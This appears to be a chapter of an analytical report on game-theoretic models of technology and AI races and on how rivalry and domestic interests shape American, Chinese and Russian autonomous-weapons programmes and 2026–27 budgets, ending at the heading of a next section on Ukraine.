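In a patent race, the first firm to complete an invention takes most of the reward. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can end such a race almost as soon as it starts. In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience, and no firm can speed up. The prize is large enough to cover one firm's costs, but not those of two firms that both continue to the end.

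The firm that starts later quits immediately, even though it could still win by luck. If both firms continued, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. From then on, the leader would never stop, and the follower would have to quit to avoid a loss. The follower can work this out in advance, so it saves its money by quitting at the start.

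Everything changes if the follower can jump ahead. This can happen when research has stages and the follower is lucky enough to make an early breakthrough first. It can also happen when the leader finds out about its rival's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues studied the delay with a game in which each firm must complete a certain number of steps. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step cheaply, or take two steps at more than twice the cost, without knowing what its rival is choosing. The best strategies near the end of the race depend on the gap:

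| Gap between the firms | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both take two steps | Both take two steps |
| One step | Sometimes takes one step, sometimes two | Sometimes quits, sometimes takes two steps |
| Two steps or more | Takes one cheap step at a time | Quits |

A numerical example shows why a narrow lead is insecure. Suppose the prize is worth 20, taking one step costs 1, and sprinting, or taking two steps at once, costs 3. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the leader always took one step, the follower could sprint, draw level and win half the time. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and the leader would be wasting money on the second step. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with the leader sprinting 70% of the time and the follower giving up 80% of the time. So the leader usually pays for the faster pace even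 though the follower has usually dropped out.

With a prize of 40, the leader sprints 85% of the time. But a bigger prize makes no difference when the leader is two or more steps ahead, because the follower still cannot catch up.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that any effect of competition on it is limited to the opening stage. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), which allows for luck in research, found that the leader makes a greater effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes.

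Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) treats military research as a race of this kind between states. Unlike a firm, a state that loses can end up worse off than if there had been no race. Suppose winning is worth V and losing is worth −L. A state that gives up gets −L. One that stays in and wins with probability p can expect pV − (1 − p)L, minus the cost of its effort. Staying in is therefore better by p(V + L) minus that cost, so fear of losing has the same effect as a larger prize.

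In the game above, this means that fear should intensify a close race but not bring a distant follower back into it. Real states, however, often keep competing from far behind. One likely reason is that second place still has value in military competition. A state can defend itself with the second-best drones, whereas the second firm to invent a drug may get nothing. Another likely reason is that states expect surprises. A breakthrough in machine learning can come from a university or a company abroad, so it is hard for a follower to be sure that it has lost.

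This means the leader can't count on the follower quitting, as it can in the patent models, and then proceed at its own pace. Weapons races also have no fixed end. Britain took the lead in 1906 with HMS Dreadnought, but within three years it had to start building ships with bigger guns.

### Pausing while ahead

A leader has more reason to pause if going too fast could bring disaster on everyone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modelled two AI firms whose profits rise as their own capabilities grow and fall as their rival's grow. In their model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

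If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, they can settle into a pattern that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. A firm that is behind always races, while the leader goes some distance past the safety line and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

Suppose that the risk of disaster is constant once the firms pass the safety line, that both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced together, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. If they slow to match it, they give up growth of 5% a year. Pacing along the safety line is then better for both than racing forever if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 5% a year. But at intermediate levels of risk, each firm will race if it expects the other to. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can then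 build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. For autonomous weapons, the condition that a disaster harms both sides is hard to meet. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle mainly harms the people nearby, and perhaps the reputation of the state that sent it. An accidental war would harm both sides, so the model fits best where autonomous weapons could set off a wider conflict, as with systems that track nuclear submarines.

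A leader that stops alone may also achieve little. In a model from Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing AI labs get through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they spend on research would extend it to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than under the common rule. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the months are not a forecast, but the result matches the usual argument of governments that lead in a weapon that they would gain little by stopping alone.

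### Who takes more risk

A state can respond to competition by working harder and spending more on testing and training, or it can take risks and save time by fielding a weapon it does not yet understand. With autonomous weapons, taking risks might mean skipping bad-weather tests or removing the operator before the software is reliable.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, then picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others,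 where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead, Δ, and on enmity, e. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety level at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

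In this model, the leader takes more risk when its lead is smaller. With e = 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance.

More information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
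|---|---|---|---|
| **High enmity, large differences in capability (e = 1, μ = 2)** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Lower enmity, small differences in capability (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5)** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner will have taken risks only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the other team is close behind. If capabilities vary a lot, as in the top row, two teams are more likely to be close together than to both be weak, so making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private. In the bottom row it is safer, although ignorance is safest in both rows.

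In this model, whoever has the higher score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended it to two states developing a dangerous military technology and let the weaker one win sometimes. Luck matters less as m, a number they call decisiveness, increases. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, it wins about 52% of the time when m = 1, 65% when m = 6 and 99% when m = 50.

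Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether states should want to know each other's capabilities. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to win if they learn they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety brings little benefit even in a close race, so openness reduces the danger on balance. Openness increases the danger when small differences decide the outcome. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch happens at a decisiveness of about m = 6.

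In the extreme case where luck plays no part, the follower is more reckless than the leader. With enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the follower chooses 0.05. The follower gives up almost all its safety to match the leader's score. The more capable state is also the more careful one when each state knows only its own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States built missiles as quickly as it could. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by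 1965 the American total was more than 1,000.

South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret. It had assembled six by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were. By contrast, the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated a slight lead over the United States when it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The launch led the US government to speed up a satellite programme that it had treated as a low priority.

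These cases are illustrations chosen to fit the model, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. The missile race also fits imperfectly, since its main result was a large number of missiles rather than a less safe design. Still, it shows that a leader can act as if it were behind. The United States was ahead by 1961 but had been acting that way because it believed it was behind. Similarly, Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to look into nuclear weapons, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

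### Followers that gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, looked more closely at when a follower gambles. In their model, two states gain knowledge at a pace that depends on luck. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

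In a simplified case, the follower is certain to lose the race if it waits. Its loss is e if it loses the race and 1 if there is a disaster. Let d be the chance that deploying now causes a disaster, and let q be the chance that deploying now ends the race, through either a win or a disaster. If the follower deploys, its expected loss is d from disasters plus (1 − q)e from losing anyway. If it waits, its loss is e, so deploying is better when qe is greater than d.

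With d = 0.11 and q = 0.5, the follower gambles if losing lowers its payoff by 0.3 and waits if losing lowers it by 0.2. It gambles only if it strongly dislikes losing and its weapon is good enough to give it a real chance, so a follower that is far behind won't gamble however much it hates the leader.

Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. When enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, the race is more dangerous when one state leads than when the two are level, because a follower that catches up can compete with a safer version. Under other conditions, the follower holds back until it draws level, and a close race is more dangerous. A leader that expects the follower to gamble may also act recklessly, deploying early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

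Stafford and colleagues use autonomous weapons as one example. If hostility between the United States and China grew while one of them had a lead in such weapons, the other might deploy its most advanced model before learning how to control the risks. Their theoretical model implies that third countries could reduce the danger either by helping the follower catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gave up. They warn against taking this too literally and think reducing enmity may work better.

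Making a technology safer can also backfire. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, where enmity is 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version of the technology if the chance of a disaster is below about 17% per deployment. Between 17% and 20%, the follower holds back until it has caught up, and above 20% the leader waits too. So a safety improvement that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer but lead to many more of them. Stafford and colleagues think something similar could happen with autonomous weapons if partial progress on safety persuades governments to field systems they had been holding back.

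Their result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues mainly because the follower has different options. In the earlier model, a leader with a big enough advantage can be perfectly safe and still be sure of winning. In their model, a follower with an inferior weapon has some chance of ending the race whatever the leader does. Swarms of cheap drones are closer to their model, since a state can do serious damage with them without having the best software.

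### An experiment with a simple race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company competing against the other's. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. If one player chose unsafe development and the other chose safe, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. Each player got 2 points if both chose unsafe and 1 point if both chose safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.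 Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 points.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than people facing 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict how they played. The results about position in the race come from later, exploratory analysis.

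The other player's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose the unsafe option. If a player's own last choice was safe, an otherwise 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option rose to about 65% when the other player had just chosen it. Being a full step further ahead had a smaller effect, lowering a 50% chance to about 43% after a round in which both had played safe. The claim that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is based on this effect.

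That second effect is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. It also reverses in some situations. For example, among players who had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe opponent, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Overall, winners chose the unsafe option more often than losers, as one would expect when unsafe choices are faster.

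The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that being behind makes them reckless. The players' situation also differed greatly from that of a defence ministry. They had a few minutes, played for small sums of money, and put only themselves at risk. A government that fields an unreliable weapon puts other people in danger, and its officials answer to voters, generals or a ruling party.

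Taken with the models, these results count against the claim that early developers feel the most pressure. Early developers that are well ahead have the least reason to take risks, and in several models they can slow down. The states that take risks are more often capable followers that expect to lose. An early developer still has strong reasons to keep working when its lead is small or when it cannot tell how large the lead is. This uncertainty is common with autonomous weapons, because a rival's most important progress may be in software that outsiders cannot see. As a result, a state that is two steps ahead may spend as if it were level with its rival.

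## Rival threats and domestic interests in American, Chinese and Russian programmes

Ministries, legislatures, armed services and companies all influence a weapons programme, and many of them could gain from it even without a rival. An early developer may therefore continue for reasons that have little to do with its lead. The models of technology races leave out such reasons because they treat each state as a single decision-maker watching its rival.

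Both explanations predict that spending will rise, but at different times. If rivalry drives a programme, spending should rise after a rival makes progress and fall when the rival falls behind. If domestic interests drive it, spending should rise when new ministers take office, budget opportunities arise or companies gain influence, and the programme should continue even if the threat changes. Public statements are again weak evidence of which explanation is right.

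### American programmes from 2012 to 2026

American policy on autonomous weapons began with safeguards in Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this approval, as are systems that defend ships or bases under an operator's supervision. The directive's stated purpose was to reduce the risk of unintended attacks, and it provided no money for weapons.

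The directive allows weapons that kill without human input if they are approved, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. Many people believe that the directive bans these weapons, and *Avoiding the AI weapons race* (Axios, 2019) described American policy this way.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had written about the spread of military AI and was by then responsible for the policy, explained that Pentagon rules come up for renewal every ten years and that technology and the department's structure had changed. The new version kept the review, added the department's ethical principles for AI and widened the exemption to cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they do not select people as targets. Neither version looks like a direct answer to a rival's programme, and the timing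 of the second owes much to the ten-year renewal schedule.

The Third Offset, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched in November 2014, fits the rivalry explanation better. The name refers to two earlier attempts to offset an opponent's larger forces with technology: nuclear weapons in the 1950s, then precision weapons and stealth in the 1970s. Hagel and his deputy, Robert Work, said that China and Russia were closing the gap in precision weapons. In early 2016 the Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on the strategy over five years, including about $3 billion on combining people and machines.

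The Third Offset produced more experiments and software than weapons. The Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones and an uncrewed ship, Sea Hunter. In 2017 it began Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video. The next administration dropped the strategy's name but kept funding much of the work.

One decision from the same period counts against the rivalry explanation. In 2016 the US Navy changed the planned successor to its X-47B drone from an armed surveillance aircraft to a refuelling tanker. The US had pioneered this type of drone and was warning about Chinese progress, and a long-range strike version could have let aircraft carriers stay further from Chinese missiles. The Navy said its fighters were spending too many flights refuelling each other, while critics suspected that naval aviators did not want a competitor.

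China was also the stated reason for Replicator, a programme that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. Hicks said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people, and promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon budgeted about $500 million a year for two years, and had fielded hundreds of the systems by August 2025. Some of them, such as the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, normally attack targets that an operator has chosen. Even full delivery would therefore not have meant thousands of autonomous weapons in the usual sense of weapons that select their own targets.

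### From $225 million to $54.6 billion

Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started in late 2025 with about $225 million, according to Trimble in *Debrief*. For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it, more than 240 times as much.

All but $1 billion of the drone group's money depended on Congress using reconciliation, an unusual procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) divides the Pentagon's request into $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, which Congress approves through annual spending bills, and $350 billion of mandatory money, which the Pentagon wanted Congress to provide through reconciliation.

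By early September 2026, three of the four main defence committees had acted on the request, and all three had backed only the $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. One of them, the Senate Armed Services Committee, also wanted to withhold some of the group's funds and some of the defence secretary's travel money until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports. In June, Senate appropriators had already cast doubt on another reconciliation bill, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’*.

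In November the appropriators offered an extra $3 billion for the group, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists as part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. That is a large increase on $225 million but a small fraction of what the Pentagon wanted.

The headline figure also says little about autonomy. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives a breakdown of the $53.6 billion in one-time money:

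| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defending against uncrewed systems | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Some of the uncrewed systems in the first row may also choose their own targets, but many cheap drones need a pilot. The Army plans to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion over two years, or about $2,900 each. It expected to deliver tens of thousands of them in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation and spoke of eventually handling millions of one-way attack drones. Oliverio notes that the $50 billion may not be the same money as in the budget request.

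On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters meant to manage the expansion. A one-page memo of 30 November set the timetable. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, officials had until 4 December to direct the armed services on careers in robotics and until the end of the month to consult Congress about the command's powers. They plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to begin operations by 1 October. Under the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

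The command's approved mission is to build affordable uncrewed forces quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost more than the weapons used. It does not mention a rival. Hegseth gave similar reasons in his September speech, saying that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread precise weapons widely (quoted in Turse, 2026, *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*). This argument about how war has changed would apply to almost any opponent.

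### Chinese and Russian programmes

China and Russia worked on similar systems throughout this period but publish much less about their spending. The dates below are for announcements, tests and first flights, which can come years after a government decides to start.

| Year | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Directive 3000.09 | – | Foundation for Advanced Research created |
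| 2013 | X-47B lands on a carrier | Sharp Sword combat drone first flies | – |
| 2014 | Third Offset announced | – | Military robotics centre created |
| 2016 | Swarm of 103 drones | Swarm of 67 drones | – |
| 2017 | Project Maven | National AI plan; swarm of 119 drones | Kalashnikov advertises an AI gun module |
| 2018 | Joint AI centre created | – | Uran-9 ground robot tested in Syria |
| 2019 | – | Defence white paper predicts "intelligent" warfare | Okhotnik combat drone first flies |
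| 2023 | Directive revised; Replicator announced | – | – |
| 2025 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group created | Parade of uncrewed aircraft and submarines | Separate branch for uncrewed forces created |
| 2026 | Autonomous Warfare Command announced | – | – |

China's national AI plan of July 2017 set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It covered military uses, but most of it concerned industry, research and public services. It set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan a year for the core AI industry. China would have had economic reasons to adopt most of this plan even if the United States had no military AI.

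The best public estimate of Chinese military spending on AI comes from purchasing records. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts from part of 2020 and estimated that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, less than 1% of China's official defence budget. Their records did not include secret contracts, so the true figure could be much higher.

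Russia's programmes have fallen well short of its ambitions. Officials set a target of making 30% of military equipment robotic by 2025. But when the army tried the Uran-9, an armed ground robot, in Syria in 2018, operators repeatedly lost contact with it and could control it only at short range. The robot was also not an autonomous weapon, because it depended on those operators. Russia's use of drones in Ukraine has since given its programmes a more immediate purpose.

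### Who responds to whom

China and the United States have each cited the other as a reason for its own programmes. The clearest Chinese example is the defence white paper of July 2019, in which China accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through technological and institutional innovation. China also predicted in the paper that warfare would become "intelligent", the Chinese term for war that relies heavily on AI. Elsa Kania (2017) found in *Battlefield Singularity* that Chinese military thinkers had studied the US Third Offset closely and worried about falling a generation behind. The Third Offset was itself partly a response to Chinese missiles, and the United States later cited the size of China's forces to justify Replicator.

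Russia copied an American institution when it created the Foundation for Advanced Research. Russian officials presented it as their answer to DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that the United States created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In March 2018, President Vladimir Putin unveiled an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, now called Poseidon, and explained Russia's new weapons as a response to American missile defence. His explanation supports the idea that states react to each other, but he was reacting to missile defence, not to autonomous weapons. Poseidon may also simply travel to a target that people have chosen in advance.

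American officials usually cite the general threat from China. The Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* justifies $113.3 billion partly by China's military build-up, without tying that build-up to autonomous weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together. In his July 2025 memo on drones, Hegseth came closer to naming a specific capability when he pointed out that adversaries together make millions of cheap drones a year. He also called drones the "biggest battlefield innovation in a generation", as quoted in Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson's *Accelerating the fight for drone dominance*.

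The timing of Chinese and Russian projects often suggests that they were not responses to the latest American ones. China showed its swarm of 67 drones in November 2016, a few weeks after the American test with 103 and two months before the Pentagon made that test public. Chinese engineers could hardly have been responding to it, though they may have known that a US Navy school had flown 50 drones together in 2015. China's Sharp Sword drone flew four months after the American X-47B landed on a carrier. Designing such an aircraft takes years, so the landing cannot have prompted it, but American experiments from the early 2000s might have. Russia set up its robotics centre in early 2014, months before the United States announced its Third Offset strategy.

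The most obvious mismatch between rival threats and spending is in the American budget, where the request for a single Pentagon group rose 240-fold in one year. No Chinese programme visible from outside changed enough in that time to explain the increase. But the war in Ukraine had shown how much cheap drones could destroy, and Ukraine and Russia had each created a separate branch for uncrewed forces before Hegseth announced his command. The United States had also fought Iran in 2026, and the Senate appropriators wrote that American operations that year had exposed shallow stocks of munitions and slowness in applying lessons from modern battlefields.

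These lessons give states a reason to build that fits neither explanation exactly. A general who sees drones destroying tanks will want both drones and protection for tanks, whichever state built the drones. The general is responding to a danger, but a rival could not remove that danger by cancelling its own programme.

### Interests inside the state

American budget politics explains the size of the request better than rivalry does. In 2025 Congress provided about $152 billion for defence through reconciliation, so the Pentagon had just seen this route work. Its acting financial chief said that the 2027 mandatory request was for things that needed a one-time increase, and that it gave the department more flexibility over when to commit the money. Under reconciliation, the armed services committees write the defence part of the bill, and the appropriations committees, which control ordinary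 spending, lose influence.

Senate appropriators were partly defending their own role when they objected to one-time money. They also had a practical reason, since manufacturers cannot plan production around a single payment. Their bill moved $5.7 billion of requested one-time money for the F-35, a crewed fighter, into the regular budget. The drone group got an extra $3 billion.

The Pentagon's own request gave older programmes the same advantage. The Pentagon asked for $1 billion in regular funding for the drone group, compared with $9.07 billion for the F-35 and $5.04 billion for the F-47, a planned crewed fighter, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also asked for $1.84 billion to start work on a new battleship. These programmes have established contractors, bases and career officers to defend them every year, while most of the drone money was one-off funding that would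 have lapsed. Domestic interests can therefore hold back autonomous weapons as well as promote them.

The new command could change this balance. It would have a four-star commander, its own budget and purchasing authority, and separate career paths for officers and enlisted personnel. Each armed service would also set up a matching command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Officers who depend on uncrewed forces for promotion will have a reason to support them even if relations with China improve. These officers will also write the doctrine for how the rest of the military uses uncrewed forces, and it is hard for units organised around a weapon to give it up.

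Companies also have an interest in these programmes. Hegseth wants to give start-ups a larger share of a market that a few big contractors dominate. In a speech, he welcomed firms "funded by our world's leading capital markets" (Fox Business, *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI, drones and space*). Investors need those firms to win orders that justify the investment. Hegseth also chose the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey and the politician Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a study of future warfare (Xinhua, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"*, 2026). They have 120 days to finish it (Stanciuc, *Project Meridian*, 2026). Luckey founded Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon.

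Critics told Turse that the study and the new command would create conflicts of interest and waste money. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors government spending, said the command was meant to avoid oversight by sending untested weapons into combat. One former official predicted a financial "fiasco". These are forecasts from opponents, some of them anonymous, about a command that does not yet exist. The conflict of interest is easier to establish, because a manufacturer is helping to define what its customer will need.

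People who warn about a race can also benefit from the warning. From 2018 to 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, argued that the United States was unprepared to compete with China. It recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former head of Google and an investor in AI companies. Because of such interests, a warning about a rival can't be treated as independent evidence of what the rival is doing. The commission may still have been right about China, and many of its members had no such investments.

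Beliefs within the armed forces may matter as much as money. In *Fighting in the Future Tense*, Sherman (2022) argues that the United States develops autonomous weapons despite growing moral objections abroad because the norms of international institutions collide with those of security professionals. Shared ideas about future war make innovation seem like a duty to those professionals. On this account, an official can sincerely believe in a rival threat that planners have largely imagined. This makes rival threats and domestic interests hard to separate as explanations, because the belief is about a rival but comes from inside the state.

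Much less evidence is available about domestic interests in China and Russia, where legislatures do not publish arguments with the defence ministry. Companies in both countries do have autonomous weapons to sell. Axios noted that China exported stealth drones advertised as capable of autonomous strikes, and the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov announced in 2017 that it had a gun module that could identify targets and make decisions by itself. American domestic interests may look stronger than Chinese or Russian ones only because more of the argument is public.

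### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions and declared the company a supply chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

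Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the main designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

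In this case the government wanted fewer limits than the company selling to it, which complicates the usual picture of contractors pushing governments to buy weapons. The case also only partly supports the rivalry explanation. DefenseScoop reported that Hegseth had announced plans in January to outpace adversaries in AI and drones and to change how the Pentagon makes such technology safe to use. But the government's main argument was about who decides how the military uses what it buys, and a defence ministry might take the same position even without a rival. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, so one company's refusal was more likely to delay its plans than to stop them.

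### Is it an arms race?

Officials and journalists often call this competition an arms race. In 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX told Axios that it saw "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race". Daan Kayser of PAX warned that autonomous weapons would spread and that enemies would use them against the states that built them. Amy Webb, who studies technology trends, objected in the same article that the term makes people think of past wars. She worried more about an economic conflict, in which China might use AI to cripple American markets.

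Paul Scharre, who worked on the 2012 directive at the Pentagon, rejected the term "arms race" for a different reason. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that military AI spending was too low to meet the usual definition. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. AI is also a general technology, closer to electricity than to a battleship, so a military that adopts it isn't necessarily building up its arms.

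Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous, because it could lead states to shorten testing or hand more decisions to machines. Neither requires high spending, and removing an operator from a drone that a state already owns may save money.

The 2026 figures weaken his argument about spending, but how much depends on which spending is counted. The drone group's request also includes purchases and logistics, so it can only be roughly compared with his 2020 figure for AI research.

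| Spending for 2027 | Billions of dollars | Share of the relevant total |
|---|---|---|
| All drones and counter-drone systems, requested | 74 | 5.1% of the request |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, requested | 54.6 | 3.8% of the request |
| Collaborative autonomy within that group, requested | 4.5 | 0.3% of the request |
| Drones and counter-drone systems, Senate bill | 6.2 | 0.6% of the bill |

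The first figure, from ExecutiveGov, is three times the 2026 level. It is also slightly more than the $71.4 billion that the Pentagon wanted for nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, according to *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026). A country that plans to spend more on drones and drone defences than on its nuclear arsenal is no longer treating them as a minor programme. But the amount specifically for autonomy is still well under 1% of the request, and so is all the drone money in the Senate bill.

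The Pentagon's total request better fits the term "arms race". It was 44% higher than the 2026 amount, close to the 50% rise over five years that Wilmes and van Waas used as their threshold. Without the mandatory money, however, the increase is only about 9%. The Senate appropriators also noted that their bill, a record in real terms, would leave defence at 3.22% of national output, well below the Cold War average.

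An arms race also requires a second country to take part. China's official defence budget grew quickly but steadily from 2022 to 2025, by about 7% a year, with no sudden jump after Replicator, though hidden spending may have followed a different pattern. According to public figures, the United States has requested a surge in spending on uncrewed weapons, and Congress has so far backed a small part of it. Nobody outside China can tell from these figures whether China is matching the surge.

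Calling the competition a race could still help to create one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race from those of being in one. If leaders believe that the winner will dominate, they have less reason to share safety research or talk to the other side, and more reason to cut corners. Rivals who hear them talk this way prepare accordingly. Scharre partly agreed, warning that treating AI as an arms race could be self-fulfilling. He also told Axios that national security bureaucracies have "strong institutional incentives" to stay ahead.

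In a stag hunt, such talk could be enough to persuade a rival to build autonomous weapons. Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In a speech published by the Pentagon, Hegseth said that the United States "must win the strategic competition for 21st century technological supremacy". Chinese readers can follow the American plans in detail because Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the new command and the $74 billion request within a day of Hegseth's announcement.

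It is harder to show that talk alone has changed a budget. Chinese strategists studied both the speeches about the Third Offset and the $18 billion plan itself, so they could have been reacting to either. Avoiding the word "race" would not have hidden the money. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is more persuasive for programmes that barely exist, such as the Third Offset in 2014 or the Autonomous Warfare Command in 2026, because rivals have little to react to except the announcement.

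## How the war in Ukraine speeds up weapon autonomy

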